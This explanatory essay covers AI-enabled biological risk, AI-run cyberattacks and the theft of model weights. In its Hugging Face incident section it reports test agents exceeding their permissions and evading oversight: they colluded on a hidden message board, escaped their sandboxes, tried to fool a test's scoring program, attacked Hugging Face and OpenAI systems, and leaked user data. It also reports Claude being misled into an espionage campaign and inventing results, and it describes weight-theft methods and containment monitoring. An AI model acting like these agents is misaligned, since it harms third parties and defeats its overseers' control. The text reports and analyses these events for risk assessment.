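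OpenAI's judgement is similar. In July 2025 it gave *ChatGPT agent* a "High" biological rating, the first for any of its products, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An independent assessment by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. Google DeepMind reported in its August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning level for this kind of harm.

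*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's newer tests, a simulation that measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. This ability matters because a novice would need much less tacit skill if robots did the bench work. The owner of an automated laboratory could still check who its customers are and what they request.

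### Mirror life

A more distant possibility is mirror life, a kind of organism that no one has made before. The molecules of life, such as proteins, have a handedness, which means they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the reversed molecules. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned that natural enzymes might be unable to break it down and that immune systems might fail to recognise it. A mirror bacterium could then spread without the usual checks, and Amodei thinks that in the worst case it could destroy all life on Earth.

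The scientists' report estimated that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within "the next one to few decades". Amodei fears that a model far more capable than today's could shorten that time. Creating them would require expert research, so the studies of novices provide almost no evidence about this risk. A motive is also harder to imagine, since the organism would threaten the attacker's own side. Mirror bacteria may be more likely to come from a legitimate laboratory pursuing longer-lasting medicines, a risk that scientists and funders could address directly by agreeing not to build complete mirror organisms.

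### How much could the yearly risk rise?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

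A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of an epidemic in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. The chance of getting through ten independent years is (1 − p)^10, so the chance of at least one epidemic is:

*1 − (1 − p)^10*

| Experts' assumption | Yearly chance | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new model ability | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| With it | 1.5% | 14.0% |
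| With it and both defences | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means an average of at least 1,200 extra deaths a year, though in most years there would be none. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level of capability after 2030. The institute found that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

These numbers are educated guesses about an event with hardly any precedents, and there is reason to suspect they are too high. Before the Active Site trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both success rates and the benefit of having a model. A score on a written test was probably a poor reason to raise the estimated risk fivefold.

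The lack of such an epidemic since April 2025 offers little reassurance. The chance of going twenty months without one is 99.5% at the lower yearly risk and 97.5% at the higher, so those months barely help show which estimate is right. The ten-year calculation also assumes a constant risk, but models in 2030 will be more capable than those the experts had in mind.

### Refusals, filters and their cost

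Users get around models' trained refusals with techniques called jailbreaks, so some developers also filter requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background make biological weapons. By 2026 the company used firmer wording, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

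SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why two layers of safeguards are better than one. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full public safeguards had refused all the requests, so those safeguards would have stopped the ones that the early version did not refuse on its own.

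Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, according to Amodei. No law required them when he wrote in January 2026, and he fears that companies will drop them to undercut each other. Classifiers also obstruct honest work. Suppose one biology conversation in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It will block about 10,000 innocent conversations for each malicious one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to cut false alarms, but kept those on risky areas such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical researchers can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting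 users makes more sense than blocking everyone, because the same question about a virus can come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

Anthropic considers the remaining risk from its own models low but not negligible. That judgement can't cover models that run without such safeguards.

### Defences outside the model

Screening DNA orders works whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer's identity. Many don't screen orders well enough. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026, no US federal rule required screening.

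Models might also learn to get round the screening. In a test of this ability, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that passing means the product would work biologically. The risk is a reason to keep improving the screening. Compulsory checks would cost little compared with an epidemic, and they would be useful even if every forecast about AI were wrong. They would not stop someone from stealing an agent or collecting one from nature.

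If an attack happens anyway, the outcome depends on how fast people respond. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, 100 cases become about 100 million in 100 days. The first Western authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine came almost eleven months after the virus's genome became public in January 2020. The G7 governments have since backed a target of 100 days. With infections doubling every five days, finding an outbreak 30 days sooner would cut the number of infections at the start of the response by a factor of 64. Routine sewage testing could give that kind of warning. Better masks, and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air in occupied rooms, could slow the spread before anyone has identified the agent.

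Models can help design vaccines and analyse the warning data. But Amodei expects attackers to keep an advantage for some time, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to organise testing, manufacture and vaccination. Governments could also try to catch attackers earlier by watching citizens more closely, but that would reduce people's freedom. Air filters and stocks of masks don't have this drawback, and they would also protect people against natural epidemics.

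## How much harm can AI-run cyberattacks do?

Spies and criminals already use AI models to break into computers, whereas there is no public evidence that anyone has made a biological weapon with a model's help. Skilled people are scarce at every stage of a break-in. An attacker needs a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Someone then has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the mistake. The slow part is moving undetected from the first computer to the ones that hold something valuable.

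AI models can help with each stage of a cyberattack. Large programs have tens of millions of lines of code, far more than human reviewers can check closely, but a model can read every line. A model can also test whether an exploit works and keep trying until one does, and developers can train models on the results, much as they do with mathematics. Most of the other work in an attack is routine, so an attacker with a small staff and many copies of a model can target many organisations at once.

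### A spying operation with few spies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

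If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, each of them could do as much with Claude as five to ten people could without it. The group mostly used standard tools that anyone can download, so Anthropic expects less experienced groups to be able to copy the approach. But Claude also made up results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates, and its report contains no technical traces that outside investigators could use to check them.

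### The Hugging Face break-in

Nobody ordered the next major attack. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, disclosed that an unknown AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the test went wrong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that protect its public products. It gave each agent, meaning one copy of a model working on one task, a separate virtual computer without internet access. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one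 another through a shared internal service, then used it to reach the internet.

Two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some objected to joining the 700 that attacked Hugging Face. One declined because the attack was "clearly unethical". Another noted that it had no permission to harm Hugging Face, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO".

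METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

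The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company's log recorded more than 17,000 actions. Staff used AI models to spot the intrusion and reconstruct it in hours instead of days, but had to switch to an open-weight model after commercial providers' safeguards blocked the analysis.

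Between July 13 and 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

The incident is better evidence of what models can do than of how OpenAI's public products behave. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when tested with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A state or criminal group running its own copy of a model could remove those instructions and software, and would have chosen a better target than a test's scoring rules. The agents took only about three days to go from their first message on the board to running code inside another company.

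### Containing the models

OpenAI missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the security response in July didn't understand what was happening. They rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the board, and the agents had a new board by July 8. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company believes the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover safeguards.

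OpenAI then encrypted and withdrew the model mainly responsible, paused some training for two weeks and put more barriers between its test environments and the internet. It announced these measures in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and added that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability.

The new barriers failed within weeks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on September 20 an agent on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. By then OpenAI had also admitted dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some of these cases, agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

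The monitoring worked better this time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that it flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the job still took two and a half hours. At two actions a second, an agent could take 18,000 actions in that time, slightly more than Hugging Face logged in the whole July attack. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains frontier models offline, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it uses its strongest models to look for ways out. A central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If someone notices the escape, that would cut the 18,000 actions to 70.

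California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in. The law requires developers to report incidents to the state if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts this kind of safety test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When the article was published in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Other developers may have had none or may not have disclosed them. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

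### The race to repair

A model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both sides. The attacker wants to exploit a flaw, and the defender wants to repair it before anyone does. Suppose a defender has just found a flaw that attackers don't yet know about, and that they are equally likely to find it on any given day. Then:

*chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair = 1 − e^(−R/T)*

R is the number of days the repair takes, T is the average number of days attackers would need to find the flaw, and e is about 2.718. The table uses invented values to show what happens when models make attackers ten times faster.

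| Attackers' average search | Repair takes 60 days | Repair takes 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 18% | 2% |
| 30 days | 86% | 18% |

If attackers speed up tenfold, defenders have to repair flaws ten times faster just to stay where they were. Finding more flaws doesn't help defenders unless they can repair them fast enough. Once they publish a repair, users have to install it quickly, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

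Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. That number could rise further, since some attacks come to light only months later.

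Large companies have kept up best with repairing security flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft can assign paid engineers to fix flaws and send the fixes to customers automatically.

Much of the world's software depends on people with few resources, including the volunteers who maintain a good deal of open-source software in their spare time. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software with its models before attackers do. VulnCheck reviewed the project's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4%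 of these flaws had a recorded fix, though the true share may be higher if the ledger is out of date, and many of the reports may be recent. Maintainers have to confirm each reported flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and release it. Hospitals, factories and utilities then have to install the repair, often on machines that they can't easily switch off.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders currently have a brief advantage, which it calls a "defender's window", and that governments should use it to fix old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Defenders have this advantage because developers can give trusted defenders their best models first. If open-weight models trail the best models by only several months, the window for any given ability is about that long, and the Glasswing figures suggest that maintainers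 are not acting fast enough to use it.

The long run looks better for defenders, because they can have a model search new software for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it, and each repair removes a flaw for good. Programmers will keep making mistakes, but a company that checks everything before release should end up with fewer exploitable flaws than it has today. The main danger is in the years before old systems have been repaired or replaced.

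### When the mathematics is weak

Encryption relies on problems that are practically impossible to solve without a secret key. Anyone who found a shortcut could read the messages that an encryption method protects, or forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an update comes from the software's maker. Repairing an ordinary flaw means changing one program, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and replacing the method across the internet takes years.

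AI produced three sets of findings of this kind in about five weeks. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption that US standards had already phased out. On November 30 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a much faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the new US standards, though they expect the attack to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, also said it remained confident in the standards.

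The third set is the most serious, and the public knows the least about it. On December 2, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name any algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They also said that the newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

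The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points to an apparent contradiction in the official warnings. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, yet a separate notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be right, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, which matters much more for military secrets than for ordinary purchases. The attack might also be too expensive to use except on valuable targets. These explanations are guesses while the algorithm remains secret. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and also saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break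 RSA-2048, which protects much of online finance. The companies haven't said whether the findings affect the elliptic-curve methods that Bitcoin uses.

The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own moves by mid-2027. They note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. A foreign laboratory or intelligence service that found the same weaknesses first would have no reason to announce them.

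### Would it be a catastrophe?

NotPetya is probably the costliest cyberattack on record. It spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a White House estimate. That is ten times the financial threshold in SB 53, and the attackers needed no AI. Deaths from cyberattacks have been much rarer than financial losses. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients over about six years, mainly by disrupting their care.

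Losing power, payments and hospitals at the same time would be much worse, partly because these services depend on one another. Shops can't take cards without electricity, hospitals need fuel deliveries to keep their generators running, and repair crews need working telephones. In a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, hackers disable 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power, at an estimated cost of between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

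The blackout of August 2003 gives a rough idea of how many people a large outage could kill. Researchers attributed about 90 extra deaths to it in New York City, which had roughly 8 million people. At the same rate, a blackout affecting 93 million people would cause about 1,000 deaths. But New York had its power back within about two days. An outage of several weeks would stop water pumps and exhaust backup fuel, and the death toll could be many times higher.

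Such an attack is hard to carry out. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Power companies also use different equipment, so attackers have had to prepare for each one separately. AI models weaken this protection because they can do much of the preparation for many companies at once. If the spies of 2025 got into four of their 30 targets, the same success rate against 1,000 organisations would get them into about 130, though breaking in to copy files is easier than shutting down a power station.

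The attackers would also have to stay hidden at every site until the chosen day. If each of 50 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovering them, their chance of staying hidden at all 50 would be 0.95^50, or about 8%, and one discovery could alert the other sites. They could avoid this problem by attacking a supplier that all the sites share. A failure at one supplier can spread widely, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days, but no attacker was interfering with their recovery.

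Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill as many people, and that defence has a better chance of keeping up with them if people invest in it. The first reason is convincing. Even if the estimate of 1,000 deaths is 50 times too low, the toll would be 50,000, far below the millions that a pandemic could kill. Cyberattacks don't spread disease, and people can restore broken computers from backups.

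The evidence so far only partly supports his second reason. Software makers can copy a fix to millions of machines in hours, while a vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture. Microsoft's record supports his view, but the backlog at Project Glasswing counts against it, and the places where a failure would kill people are often slow to install fixes. The comparison with biology also concerns the worst case, and serious cyberattacks are much more likely than engineered pandemics. Cyberattacks can also do harm without breaking anything, since an intruder might copy the weights of a frontier model and run it without its owner's filters.

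## How could a model's weights be stolen, and what could the thief do with them?

Weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive, running it is cheap, and a thief pays only to run it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a working day would cost at most $1.20, and $78 million would pay for at least 65 million of those days.

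The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but this is a small obstacle. Many engineers have to know the architecture, so one of them could memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights are easier to guard because they fill a very large file that few employees need to read in full. RAND therefore studied how to protect the weights, not other secrets.

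### The ways in

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others included government security specialists and people who study insider threats. The team listed the attack methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, and kept a method if they found a real case of it or enough experts vouched for it. This left 38 methods in nine categories. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security.

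| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Breaking the access system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in the login software |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
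| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with equipment before delivery |
| People | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Fewer than half of these methods are hacking in the ordinary sense. A company could write software with no security flaws and still lose its weights to a bribed technician, and money spent defending against one category of attack does little to prevent the others. Some physical methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

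The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, physical access and the abilities of the best-funded states, so the study's ratings are least certain for the attackers who probably want the weights most. RAND suspects that its ratings for these attackers are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

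### Five levels of protection

The levels SL1 to SL5 come from a RAND scale with one level for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins, regular updates, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
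| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, a ban on personal devices nearby, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, and hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers |

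The levels also differ in how many independent layers of defence they require, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is:

*chance of success = 0.3^(number of layers)*

| Level | Layers | One attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
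|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.8% | 56% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

The 30% is invented, but the last column shows why a state is much harder to keep out than a gang. RAND says the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, though they wouldn't aim them all at one company. The real odds are probably worse for the defender, because layers are never fully independent. An administrator who works for a foreign intelligence service might be able to get past several layers, and a forgotten copy of the weights on another server may have no protection at all.

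RAND's experts disagreed about what the top two levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

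### Slowing the file down

The size of the weights gives a defender one unusual advantage. A list of passwords can leave a building in a fraction of a second, but a frontier model takes much longer:

*transfer time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second*

A trillion model weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief who can send out 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband, needs about 44 hours to copy them. If the owner limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about 185 days.

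A slow theft gives the owner more time to notice. If monitoring has a 2% chance each day of spotting the transfer, it will catch 4% of thefts that last 44 hours and 98% of those that last 185 days.

RAND reports a heated debate about such limits, with some experts calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. A rough calculation suggests that whether a limit that low is practical depends on the work. Text takes up only about four bytes a token. At the speeds Epoch AI estimated for long inputs, a rack of 72 chips would send its users about 0.35 megabits of text a second, well under the limit. With short inputs, the same rack would write about 40 times as much and need 14 megabits a second, which is enough to leak the file in about two weeks. Images and video would need even more. Researchers also have to move weights between machines, so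 a limit that suits a rack serving customers could bring a research cluster to a halt.

Anthropic included limits on outgoing bandwidth in the stronger security standard, called ASL-3, that it introduced in May 2025. Thieves have several ways to weaken this defence, though:

- **Compression.** Storing each weight less precisely, at half a byte instead of two, shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes at some cost in quality. At 1 megabit a second it then takes 46 days to send, and monitoring with a 2% daily chance would catch only about 61% of thefts.
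- **Several routes.** An intruder who controls many machines can take a different part of the file from each, so the owner has to watch the total as well as each connection.
- **Insiders.** An employee with direct access can copy 2 terabytes to a fast portable drive in about half an hour, and network limits have no effect on a drive in a pocket. Anthropic's standard also includes a system of two-party authorisation, which would force a dishonest employee to deceive or recruit a colleague.
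- **Physical theft.** Someone who takes the storage hardware itself doesn't need a network connection. Encryption helps here, provided that the thief doesn't get the keys as well.

Limits on outgoing data are therefore most useful against a remote hacker, and only if someone is monitoring the transfers. They don't protect the model's training methods, because these may be only a few lines of code.

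### Where the laboratories stand

No developer publishes its RAND security level. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 measures and that some were much further behind.

The estimates had barely changed eighteen months later. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Financial Times article of December 4, in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, also said that neither fully meets SL3.

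Anthropic objected that RAND had made these assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but a weaker one to doubt the general conclusion, which Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 supports. According to Faisal, the company wrote that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders, and states that exploit previously unknown flaws, as outside the scope of its current protections.

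Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential material, as financial auditors have. That would settle the dispute between Anthropic and its critics without giving attackers a description of the defences. An audit would also have to cover the companies that own the data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the cloud firms that host Claude, argues that weights are no safer than the cloud provider's security makes them, and that Anthropic probably can't keep its promise to protect them from corporate spies at those firms. An Anthropic employee replied that the company's protections seemed to meet the standard, but admitted not knowing every detail of how it had vetted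 its partners.

### What the companies have promised

The security commitments in developers' published safety frameworks are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly, recommending about SL2 for a model that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed the kinds of control that its riskier models need but didn't name a RAND level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

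Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its safety policy. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies on published goals, regular risk reports and outside reviewers. Goals are easier to miss than binding conditions, but a condition that nobody knows how to meet doesn't protect anything, and a dated public goal at least lets outsiders see when the company is late.

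The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to substantially harden its internal systems by July 1, 2027. The company also wants central records of all critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its models could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. But if both dates hold, a model that any major state would want could exist for months before the company finishes the hardening.

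OpenAI decided to train frontier models offline to contain its agents, which should also help protect the weights from theft. Both companies are recruiting people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

### Getting to SL5

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. When she spoke in May 2025, the group aimed to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the group has been building prototypes, and another organisation, the Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure computing clusters.

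Thiergart argues that AI companies would find it difficult to copy the methods governments use to protect secrets from foreign states. Security clearances take too long, many of the best engineers aren't US citizens, and few of them would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. In secret government programmes, people are also told only what they need to know, which would badly slow research that depends on sharing results. Companies don't have time to replace their foreign suppliers either. She is also unsure whether a laboratory could keep serving customers at SL5.

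Rosen agrees that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access could slow development, according to Mehta. She thinks the US government should help by sharing classified assessments of the threat. A company that adopts these security measures alone may fall behind a less careful rival, so each developer has a reason to wait.

Anthropic's experience suggests that isolating networks is difficult but may be feasible. In May 2026 the company doubted that it would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was measuring how much they slowed the work. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. However, it put much less effort into comparable physical protection, and someone could still steal a hard drive from an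 isolated network.

Anthropic has also built a tool to check whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This would help expose tampering and might reveal an intruder trying to smuggle data out among ordinary answers. Anthropic has added digital signatures to its internal traffic for this purpose, and so far they have detected one harmless glitch.

### Known leaks and thefts

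According to RAND, at least one leading model had leaked irretrievably by 2024, or two on a looser count. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak seems to have required breaking into a data centre, because Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders and were relying solely on them not to share the weights.

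The best-documented spying case involves trade secrets, not weights. According to Thiergart, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than 500 documents about chip design. US prosecutors say he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google is widely regarded as a leader in security, yet it took a long time to notice one employee copying documents.

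Intruders have also got into OpenAI's systems. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal discussion forum in 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it keeps its models. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, who used Claude. Stealing the weights would take more than a break-in, and OpenAI may have kept them well away from whatever the researchers reached. Still, SL3 is supposed to stop world-famous criminal gangs, and the Hacktron team was three people using a model that anyone could buy. OpenAI's own agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of its research computers two months earlier.

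As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but a theft could have happened without becoming public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice, and a spy agency would want to keep the theft secret. A company that did find out might prefer to tell only the government.

Imagine someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen such a model, and that the public would have heard about one such theft in five. The lack of news should lower their estimate only slightly:

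*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%*

The lack of public reports of stolen weights is much stronger evidence that the weights are safe if most thefts would come to light than if most would stay secret. RAND's experts said that few top-level state operations ever become public, which gives more support to the view that most thefts would stay secret. The lack of reports therefore doesn't show that the weights are safe, or that someone must have taken them.

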